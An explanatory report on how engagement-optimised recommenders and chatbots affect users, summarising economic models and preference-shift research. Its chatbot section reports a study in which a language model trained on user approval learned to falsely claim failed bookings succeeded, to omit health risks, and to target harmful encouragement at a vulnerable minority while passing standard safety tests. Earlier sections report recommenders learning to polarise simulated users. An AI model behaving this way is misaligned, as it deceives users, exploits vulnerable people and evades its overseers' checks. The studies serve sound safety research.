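Subscription services also rank by engagement, so advertising cannot be the only reason to do it. Netflix charges a monthly fee and earns nothing extra right away when a subscriber watches for another hour. It still invests heavily in recommending what people will watch.

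In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues modelled how two million American Netflix subscribers chose among about 7,000 films and series. They estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler.

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The type of method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
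| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The researchers used engagement and the variety of what people watch as a stand-in for the recommender's value to Netflix, because earlier research linked both to satisfaction and to keeping subscribers. They declined to make precise claims about its value to users. Their figures are estimates from a model, and most of them worked for Netflix. But the company also ran a randomised experiment that changed which types of title it recommended, and the model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles matched the results fairly well (a correlation of 0.86).

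A Netflix recommendation tripled the chance that an average user would watch a title. But this effect accounted for only 7% of the difference in viewing between the users who got a recommendation and an average user who didn't. About half the difference arose because Netflix picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 42% because those people also responded more strongly to the recommendation.

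Netflix aims to keep subscribers, but cancellations are slow and noisy to measure. If 2% of subscribers cancel each month, a test would need roughly 300,000 people in each group to reliably detect a fall to 1.9%. People watch far more often than they cancel, so tests can measure a change in viewing sooner. Similarly, advertisers may learn from clicks because sales are rare.

Netflix has sold a cheaper plan with ads since November 2022, so it no longer depends on subscriptions alone. But it was already recommending titles by predicted viewing years before that, so a service can optimise for engagement without selling ads.

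Advertising may give a platform a stronger reason to increase viewing. Suppose a Netflix subscriber on a plan without ads is certain to renew and is deciding whether to watch for a third hour tonight. Netflix gains nothing from that hour, while a platform that shows 30 ads an hour at one cent each would gain 30 cents. A subscription service without ads has reason to increase viewing only insofar as it affects renewals. We can't measure how much this matters in practice by comparing Netflix with X or TikTok, because the services also differ in what they show and who makes it.

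### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI sold subscriptions to its chatbot ChatGPT before it sold ads there, and it first priced the ads by the thousand impressions. Quartz (2026) reported in April that advertisers in the pilot could now pay by the click, with bids of $3 to $5. Selling impressions had let OpenAI start sooner, because it didn't need a system for tracking clicks, but advertisers who wanted measurable results had stayed away. Google had made the same move from impressions to clicks between 2000 and 2002.

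OpenAI still sells both impressions and clicks. The default maximum bid for a thousand impressions is $60, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding*. If advertisers paid their full bids, OpenAI would earn the same amount from $3 clicks when 2% of impressions led to a click, and from $5 clicks when 1.2% did.

OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* argues that people using ChatGPT are often close to a decision, so a click "can be a meaningful signal that an ad was relevant". Google used click-through rate in the same way in 2002. According to OpenAI's help page, the system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". It considers the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, hints from the advertiser and, if the user has personalisation switched on, some information from their wider use of ChatGPT. PPC Land describes the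 auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. That would fit a score of bid times predicted clicks, but also a score in which relevance means something other than predicted clicks.

The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, so choosing an ad is a separate step from writing the answer. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence the answers and said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The second claim matters because the revenue formula also applies to a chatbot, where more conversations leave room for more ads. To test that claim, outsiders would need to know which measures OpenAI uses to choose between two versions of the chatbot.

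## Formal models: when more engagement leaves users worse off

A company that earns nothing from extra use may still choose the version of its product that people use more, because use seems to show what they want. Economists call this reasoning *revealed preference*. If someone watches another episode instead of going to bed, the episode was presumably worth more to them than the sleep. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe this as the dominant justification for recommender systems: the software works out what users prefer, and giving it to them makes them better off. They argue that the justification has no coherent foundation.

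Engagement is useful evidence of what users want. People abandon dull videos and skip songs they dislike, and platforms record far more of this behaviour than they could ever collect in surveys. But the case for maximising engagement assumes that people choose what is best for them, that more use means more benefit, and that creators make the same content however the platform ranks it. Theorists have built models that drop one of these assumptions while keeping users' preferences fixed. In most of these models, the platform predicts behaviour perfectly but still makes poor choices for its users.

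### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. Their model leaves out advertising, and the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do, not how they feel.

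A user watches a stream of videos, and two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, decide whether to continue. With probability p, the video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and the user stops if it has lost interest. After each video, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. A video is worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards. For each video, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would have done instead.

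Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content and q its *span*. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and the impulsive self then adds another p/(1 − p). This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second formula counts only what the reflective self cares about. If it comes out negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

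The table shows what happens as moreishness rises when v is 3 points, W is 1 point and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Videos watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 16.5 videos and leave the user 1.5 points worse off, so the user stays away. The longest session the platform can get is 15 videos, at a moreishness of 10/11, where the user's net gain is zero. If a platform kept testing slightly more moreish content, sessions would get longer with each test until its users suddenly quit.

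The platform could not detect the harm from session lengths alone. Both changes below raise the average session from five videos to six, but one helps the user and the other harms them.

| Change | Videos watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| Span rises from 0.8 to 0.83 | 6 | 12 |
| Moreishness rises from 0 to 0.5 | 6 | 9 |

Moreish content isn't always worse for users, because people often enjoy what grabs them. If v rises from 3 to 4 as moreishness, p, goes from 0 to 1, the user does best when p is about 0.55, watching 6.2 videos for a net value of 11.5 points. A platform that maximised viewing would raise p to 0.94, where the user watches 19.7 videos and gets no net value.

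The user's reflective self correctly foresees how an average visit will go, so even a very moreish feed can leave the user worse off than a better feed would, but never worse off than having no app. But someone who thinks the moreishness is 0.8 when it is really 0.92 opens the app expecting to gain 6 points and loses 1.5. Experiments are needed to measure how badly people misjudge themselves.

One can also object that the model gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. A person who watches nine more videos than they meant to may laugh through all of them. If that pleasure was worth more than whatever they put off, the longer session left them better off, and the model counts it as a loss only because it measures welfare by the preferences of the self that disapproves.

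### When viewing is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most-watched feed can differ in only two ways from the one that is best for the user. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per video.

The second can happen to a person with no impulsive self. Someone wants to mend a dripping tap, and the time each video takes is worth 1 point to them. One clear video worth 11 points would leave them 10 points ahead. A rambling series that takes five videos on average, each worth 2 points, would leave them only 5 ahead. If the platform offers only the series, it still makes sense for them to keep watching, and the platform records five times as much viewing while they get half the benefit.

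Viewing and value nearly agree if no available feed is very moreish and all of them give about the same value per video. Let a be the highest moreishness on offer, and let every feed's value per video lie within d of some typical value v₀. By choosing the feed with the most viewing, the platform costs the user at most

2dT + a(v₀ + d)/(1 − a)

where T is the average session length under the best feed. With v₀ = 3, d = 0.1, T = 5 and a = 0.1, the loss is at most 1.3 points out of about 10. With a = 0.5 it could be as much as 4.1.

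Whether a platform can trust engagement therefore depends on what it shows. The same company could be right to trust viewing figures for its lectures but not for its celebrity gossip. Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate moreishness for any real service, so we can't use their results to work out how many platforms can trust engagement.

The models suggest that a platform could test whether its content is moreish, or hard to put down, by adding pauses to the feed. People who are still interested will carry on, while those who are merely hooked get a chance to leave. A large number of exits at every pause is therefore a sign of moreish content. Another sign is that visits grow longer while fewer people visit. Even small surveys help. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

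The number of suggestions on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has an independent 10% chance of catching the impulsive self, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 65%. A longer list also gives the reflective self better options. Choosing the list's length by viewing figures tends to make it too long, though Kleinberg and colleagues found a case where a longer list would have meant less viewing and more value.

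### What data could separate temptation from value

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item a user picks rather than how long they stay. Each item has *enrichment*, the value the user really wants from it, and *temptation*, its immediate pull. Users choose by a weighted average of the two.

Users also choose between the platform and whatever else they could be doing. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

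Anwar and colleagues use two examples to illustrate the problem: a user who might otherwise gamble online and a student who should be revising for an exam. The scores below are invented. Both people give enrichment a weight of 25% and temptation a weight of 75%, which is typical of the users in the paper's simulations. Gambling has an enrichment of −2 and a choice score of 4, and revision has an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 3. The last two columns show the enrichment each person ends up with.

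| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | If the alternative is gambling | If the alternative is revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 0 | 2 | −2 (gambles) | 9 (revises) |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

A platform that ranks by clicks recommends cat videos to both the gambler and the student. Recommending the most enriching item instead does not help the gambler, who ignores it. The student also ignores it but goes back to revising, which is the best result available. The right recommendation therefore depends on what the person would do otherwise, and sometimes it is one they will turn down.

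An extra recommendation can hurt the user in this model, though it can't in standard models because the user is free to ignore it. If the platform shows the gambler cat videos alongside the science show, the gambler picks the cat videos and gets 1 point instead of 5.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full knowledge of its users, apart from which alternative is available at a given moment, should recommend the item with the highest value of

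P(user picks it) × its enrichment + P(user doesn't) × average enrichment of the alternative

To use this rule, a platform has to tell enrichment from temptation. Clicks are not enough, because a click may reflect either one. The method adds ratings, on the assumption that people think harder when they rate something than when they pick it. If enrichment has a weight of 75% in ratings and 25% in choices, then

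enrichment = 1.5 × rating − 0.5 × choice score

The documentary is rated 6 and the cat videos 3, and the formula recovers their enrichments of 8 and 1. If two items have the same rating, the one people choose more readily is less enriching. If people rated as impulsively as they chose, their ratings would add no information beyond their choices.

A real platform would have to estimate the weights as well, from records of what it recommended, what each person picked and when they picked nothing. It would also need a short survey on how worthwhile people find their time away from the platform, because it can't learn that from its logs.

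In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the method produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, pure temptation or pure enrichment. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than its own content, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people on the platform. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from the site MovieLens, but had to simulate what people were offered because the dataset doesn't record it. Their results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but don't show how much of real viewing is temptation. The model fits YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than a feed where they see each post as soon as they scroll to it.

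### Creators who add both quality and clickbait

Creators decide what to make partly based on what the platform will show. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who each choose how much quality and how much *gaming* to put into their content, where gaming means tricks such as clickbait headlines or sensational language. Both raise engagement. Users like quality and dislike gaming, but gaming takes creators less effort to get engagement.

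Users in this model have no impulsive self. They can judge a post in advance and look at it only if doing so is at least as good as leaving, so revealed preference holds for every choice. But the content depends on the ranking, so the assumption that it stays fixed fails.

In a simple version of the model,

engagement = quality + gaming

value to the user = 1 + quality − gaming

The model has two creators and identical users. A creator gains 1 from being shown to the user, loses 1 for each unit of quality, and loses nothing by gaming. Each creator therefore adds gaming until the user is barely willing to look. Users tolerate more gaming in a better post, so the creators still compete on quality. If one creator always made the same post, the other could make a slightly better one and win every time. In equilibrium, each therefore picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, and the higher of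 the two averages 0.67.

The table compares this with a platform that picks posts at random and with one that ranks by quality alone. The second is an ideal, because platforms often can't observe quality directly.

| Ranking by | Average quality | Average gaming | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement gives creators as much reason to invest in quality as ranking by quality does, but it also leads them to game the ranking, which cancels everything the user would have gained. A random feed gives creators no reason to invest in quality or gaming, and the user is better off with the plain posts that result. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for any group of identical users who would get some value from a post made with no effort. If such a post is worth nothing to them, they gain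 nothing from either engagement ranking or a random feed.

The model also predicts that the best posts contain the most clickbait, because users tolerate clickbait only when a post is good enough to make up for it. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 people about tweets from their own feeds. They used the author's anger as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The two had a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. Likes are a poor measure of quality, since anger may itself attract them.

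Surprisingly, the average quality of what people see falls when gaming takes more effort. In the example, average quality is 0.67 when gaming takes no effort. It drops to 0.14 when a unit of gaming takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, because creators then spend much of their effort on gaming. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. But users would be slightly worse off, because the better-made posts would come with much more clickbait. In the example, the value to the user is 0 when gaming takes no effort and about 0.08 when it takes half as much effort as quality.

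Ranking by engagement can leave users better off than a random feed when they differ in how much gaming they tolerate. A post that a less tolerant user will only just accept gives a more tolerant user a net benefit. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of user, fairly similar in tolerance, where this benefit is enough to make engagement ranking better. When the two kinds differ widely in tolerance, the random feed can again be better.

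When users differ greatly, ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. Each creator then aims at one small group and invests little, since there are few people to win. With enough such groups, ranking by quality could bring in more engagement than ranking by engagement, so a company funded by advertising might have a selfish reason to rank by quality. When all users are alike, ranking by engagement brings in at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

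The assumption that people can judge a post in advance is odd for clickbait, which works largely because readers can't tell from the headline what the post contains. If readers in the model could be fooled, creators could push a post's value below zero.

### When good work pays off too slowly

Some problems with creators would remain even if a platform measured welfare perfectly. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2026), Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues study a platform that learns how much each recommendation benefited the user and aims to maximise that benefit, and they find that creators' effort still falls towards zero.

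The platform in this model recommends creators based on their record, before it has seen their latest work. Standard learning methods adjust their recommendations less as evidence builds up, to avoid overreacting to noise. Each new good video therefore has less influence on a creator's future recommendations, but takes as much effort to make as before. Creators also value later rewards less, so eventually the effort isn't worth it.

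Hu and colleagues prove an upper limit on effort. If the cost of a video rises with the square of the effort, the platform's learning steps shrink as 1/√t and there are many rounds still to come, the limit in round t is roughly

β/(1 − β) × 1/√t

where β is how much a creator values a reward in the next round compared with one now. For β = 0.9, the limit is about 0.9 after 100 rounds and 0.09 after 10,000.

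The proposed remedy is to punish creators who produce low-quality work. With a suitable standard, a creator who falls below it loses many future recommendations, however long their record, and creators' effort no longer declines over time.

How far this applies depends on how a platform treats new work. A platform that tests each new video on a few viewers and promotes it based on the results rewards effort almost immediately. The model also assumes that creators plan all their work at the start, so they can't respond to how the platform treats them.

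### Advertising compared with subscription

Kleinberg and colleagues leave money out of their model, but we can add it to compare two ways of funding a platform. In the first table above, a feed with no moreishness gave the user 5 videos and 10 points of value per visit, and one with a moreishness of 0.9 gave 14 videos and 1 point. Suppose a point is worth one cent to the user and ads bring in half a cent per video. The figures below are in cents per visit.

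| Moreishness p | Ad revenue | Most the user would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |

A platform that lives on ads prefers the moreish feed, and one that charges a fee prefers the other.

However, a subscription doesn't guarantee that the user gets the benefit. If the service charges the full 10 cents, the user keeps nothing, whereas the free, moreish feed would leave them with 1 cent. The user is better off with the subscription only if something, such as competition, keeps the fee below 9 cents.

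The comparison assumes that users are all alike, that ads don't bother them and that they know before paying how a visit will go. The last assumption matters most, because a subscriber who wrongly expects to stop once they have had enough would pay 10 cents for either feed. The service would then have no reason to make its feed less moreish until people noticed and cancelled. The service must also know what a visit is worth to its users. Netflix, for example, has reason to judge by viewing because cancellations are slow to measure, but a service that does this may choose the moreish feed by mistake.

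*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) compares advertising with subscription for AI services that answer queries. In its model, users can leave or start paying. Welfare is the company's payoff plus the user's benefit from each query, and the model assumes that counting this benefit changes neither how people behave nor what the company earns. A company that maximises revenue therefore ignores it. If an ad earns the company 2 cents, after allowing for any users it drives away, but makes the answer worth 3 cents less to the user, the company shows the ad and total welfare falls by a cent.

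## Models and simulations: whether recommenders gain by changing their users

The models in the previous section keep users' preferences fixed, but what a system shows users can also change what they want, which is called a *preference shift*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does better if it changes "the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it only shows people what they already like to click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. In 2021, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the passage and asked whether there was evidence that recommender systems were changing what users prefer.

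A system that maximises clicks does not benefit from predictability alone, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Suppose half of all posts are about politics. One user clicks on 10% of all posts, whatever the topic, while another clicks on 20% of the political posts and ignores the rest. Both click on 10% of posts overall, but a feed of only political posts would get twice as many clicks from the second user as from the first. Russell's argument depends on users becoming predictable in this way, so that some kind of content reliably gets more clicks from them.

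It also needs three premises:

- Content changes preferences in a way that raises later clicks.
- The system's score counts those later clicks.
- Training can find a *policy*, meaning a rule for what to show given the user's history, that takes advantage of this.

### Training on the next click, or on all of them

In this invented example, an app shows each user one post a day for two days. Users click on 10% of local news posts and 6% of angry political posts, but seeing an angry political post on the first day raises their chance of clicking on one the next day to 18%.

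| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks per 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| News | News | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| News | Politics | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Politics | News | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Politics | Politics | 6 + 18 = 24 |

A model trained to predict the next click, like the ad models described earlier, leads the app to show news on both days. The log loss on today's prediction depends only on whether the user clicks today, so training does not reward the model for extra clicks tomorrow.

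*Reinforcement learning* trains a system on the total reward that follows each choice. Over two days, such a system would learn to show politics twice, because doing so loses 4 clicks today and gains 8 tomorrow. Engineers usually give later rewards less weight, but showing politics twice still gives the higher total as long as a click tomorrow counts for more than half as much as a click today.

One-step training removes the reward for changing users, but users may change anyway. If they had started with an 11% chance of clicking on politics, the one-step model would have shown them politics on the first day and shifted their preferences by accident.

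Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed this kind of accident. Their recommender learns from the response to each recommendation as if tastes were fixed, but tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. They derived equations for the average long-run behaviour of the system and its users. Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns what the population prefers. But the more it recommends its current best guess instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarise users.

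For example, a listener who likes jazz and folk equally may happen to skip the first folk song. If the recommender rarely experiments, it then plays jazz, the listener grows fonder of jazz, and the new data seem to confirm that the listener preferred jazz all along. The analysis assumes that tastes drift towards recommended content, so it doesn't show how strong the drift is in real listeners.

### How testing can bring the incentive back

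A company may train its models only on the next click and still reward long-term effects when it chooses between them. Suppose the app tests two one-step models on separate groups of users for two days. Model A predicts correctly and shows news, which brings 20 clicks per 100 users. Model B wrongly predicts an 11% click rate for politics and shows politics on both days, which brings 24. The app keeps B, whose mistake happened to change users profitably. If the test had lasted one day, A would have won by 10 clicks to 6.

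In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that a system has an incentive to change users whenever doing so would improve its score, and that the incentive is hidden if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it. An engineer who doesn't know about the incentive may cause the system to start acting on it by changing the learning method, even if the scoring stays the same.

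They tested this with *population-based training*, which trains many models side by side. It regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In one test, a model plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round. The models were trained to maximise only their score in the current round, so they should not have cooperated. They almost never did without selection, but they often did with selection from a large population.

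Selection was not the only cause. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore all future rewards. It had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation seemed to bring an immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that selected among its models by how accurately they predicted clicks. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. At the same accuracy, models trained with selection caused more drift than those trained without it if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below. Some drift was certain with or without selection, because the simulation assumes that seeing an article on a topic always increases interest in it.

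A possible remedy is to move models between groups of users, so that no model benefits from its own earlier effects. On the second day of the two-day example, model A would serve the users who had seen politics under model B. If A adapted to their new taste, it would get 10 clicks on the first day and 18 on the second, and B would get only 6 each day. The remedy worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

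### Simulated users and planned shifts

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether Q-learning would find a policy of the kind Russell describes when it did count later clicks. Their system recommends 30 posts to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever partisan users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research into polarisation on social media, but simplified it greatly.

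The system learned a three-phase strategy. It first identified which side the user was on, then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mostly posts from the user's own side, which were now more popular. It used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training. It showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

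The timing makes sense because an early loss can be recovered over more recommendations. The system loses 0.3 clicks on average when it shows the strong left user a right-wing post. When that post is the first of the 30 recommendations, the system recovers the loss if the user's click rate on left-wing posts rises by just over one percentage point for the other 29. With only five recommendations left, the rate would have to rise by six points.

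A much simpler policy performed about as well. It recommended posts at random for the first ten and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept leading to the polarising strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that, in this simulation, a company could avoid deliberate polarisation with little loss in performance.

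Avoiding preference shifts involved a larger trade-off in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues. The simulated users choose from a list of items, and their tastes gradually adapt to what they expect the system to offer. The researchers compared a one-step system with reinforcement learning, then added a penalty for moving users' tastes outside a trusted region.

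They defined that region with two reference points, the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. Each system has three scores, one for engagement and two for how much someone with each set of reference tastes would have valued the chosen items.

| Training | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
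| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the one-step system, but users ended up choosing things that were worth nothing by their original tastes. The one-step system shifted tastes in the same direction, though less. The penalty prevented most of the shift but cut engagement by 30%, to below the one-step system's level. The improvement in the last two columns is partly built in, because the penalty trains the system on those scores.

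A real platform can't observe users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and used it to simulate users. The penalty still worked with this model. The model overestimated the total across the three scores for the system without a penalty, at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, but it ranked the two systems correctly.

These results show that the three premises together are enough to produce the behaviour Russell described, but not that the first premise holds for real people. Carroll and colleagues made their simulated users choose less randomly when their tastes were in certain regions, so that a system could get more engagement by moving them there. They say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive, and that not all real settings are like this.

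### Evidence from YouTube and Amazon

Some platforms use reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), live tests of YouTube's method changed watch time by less than 1%. Each test measured the effect of one component, so the figures don't show how much reinforcement learning adds overall. They also can't show whether viewers got better matches for their existing tastes or whether their tastes changed.

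YouTube's method learns from records of what an earlier system showed, which limits the policies it can find. In the two-day example, if the earlier system never showed political posts, the records contain no sign that the click rate can rise to 18%. A system that experiments more can learn more about what people like and how to change their tastes.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for evidence of preference manipulation in about 51 million customer ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. His measure, *barrier to exit*, is meant to capture how much effort it takes users to show the system that their tastes have changed.

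Rystrøm calculates a "barrier to exit" for, say, a reader who tires of thrillers. For each period, he adds up the reader's star ratings, weighted by how well each book fits the thriller category. He then marks when this total rises above the reader's usual range and when it later falls below that range. The barrier to exit is the sum of the totals between those two points, so it is higher if the reader rated many thrillers, or rated them highly, before the total fell below the range.

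After adjusting for how many books people rated during the change, he found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. The trend is statistically clear, but its cause is unclear. The data don't include what Amazon recommended, what people looked at or what they bought without rating. If reviewers became more generous and all ratings rose by 10%, the barrier would also rise by 10%, even without any recommendations from Amazon.

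The measure also covers only people who rated many books and whose ratings moved from one extreme to the other, which left about 50,000 users, or roughly one in 300. Rystrøm says he did not find a "smoking gun". His study is a useful attempt to measure preference shift outside a simulation, but it is weak evidence that recommendations caused such a shift.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

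A chatbot can learn from a user's thumbs-up much as a feed learns from likes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from users simulated with language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings, then used the new version in the next round.

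In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and gave bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

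The smoking case is closest to Russell's argument, because the chatbot's score improved when it influenced what the user did next. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, though they think a chatbot could learn to identify users who would react this way. In a third setting, modelled on therapy, the chatbot exploited wishes that users already had. Users said, for instance, that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and gave the chatbot good ratings if it encouraged them.

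Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the susceptible group.

An invented example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 70% of the time.

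| Chatbot's policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

Treating the groups differently gets the highest approval. The gain is only 1.2 percentage points, and a company that looked at the average would see a slight improvement in its chatbot.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting, where the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out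 of travelling instead.

The study had no real users, and its conversations had only one or two steps. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The results are therefore weak evidence about slow changes in what people want. They do show that a system can learn to treat a vulnerable minority differently without anyone intending it, provided that those users reward bad advice and that something in the conversation identifies them.

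Later work has moved closer to real users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. They do not test whether training on users' approval makes a model more manipulative.

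*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes the second development, a simulator that uses a language model trained on engagement logs to predict how users will react. Its predictions improved as the history provided for each user grew from 10 entries to 150. A developer could train a recommender against such a simulator without experimenting on people. But a simulator can predict the next reaction well and still be wrong about how months of recommendations would change someone, and a recommender trained on it would inherit the error.

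### Has the user changed?

A user whose feed fills up with politics after they see a few political posts may have liked politics all along, even if the change looks like a shift in preferences. In the two-day example, the user's true rate might always have been 18%, and the app's 6% estimate might have been stuck too low, as can happen with a new ad.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) includes this possibility in the framework for a field experiment. A temporary campaign shows people more of some type of content, and their responses correct the system's estimate of their tastes. The feed stays different after the campaign ends because of what the system has learned. A researcher who looked only at the feed, or at clicks on it, could mistake this for a change in the user.

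Users' choices may also change because they are learning what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who have fixed tastes but must discover them by trying things. Their choices can shift and seem inconsistent, much as if their preferences were changing. The provider can still influence what they learn by choosing what they try. Offering one product at a time teaches them most about their tastes, while some bundles teach them nothing and keep them buying because of a mistaken belief.

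To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure what people want before and after changing the feed, using evidence from outside it. Some experiments on real feeds have done this for political opinions.

### Which shifts are bad?

Even when a recommender is proven to shift users' preferences, they may welcome the change. Someone who asks a music service for an introduction to jazz hopes to like jazz more. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues used would still apply to the service, because the listener's tastes would move away from both the original ones and those produced by a random feed. They acknowledge that their method penalises some harmless systems.

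Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to using a random feed as the standard for natural change. They think that whether a shift is bad depends on people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A cookery site that gave him a taste for them would help him, but a site that made a reluctant smoker keen on smoking would not help the smoker. People also care how their preferences change. They may welcome a taste they chose to acquire but resent the same taste if a company deliberately gave it to them.

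*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast users' preferences shift. It compares a user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the change at each step and the total. This would rule out large shifts without requiring anyone to decide which are good, but it would also slow down the jazz lover. The limit also depends on the choice of baseline, and the paper accepts that the right one varies with culture and stage of life.

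Clicks alone can't reveal meta-preferences or distinguish temptation from enrichment. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites the economist Amartya Sen's view that we also need introspection and discussion to learn what people prefer.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a platform could tell users what it thinks they like and ask whether they agree. If the platform could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could also ask for consent first. But they warn that a system could get around this by also changing users' meta-preferences (their preferences about what to prefer), so that users approve of the change.

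## Independent experiments that change what a feed shows

A platform can test how a ranking affects people at any time by showing different feeds to randomly chosen groups. Outside researchers have to ask the platform for help, pay users to change their settings, or persuade them to install a browser extension that rearranges the feed.

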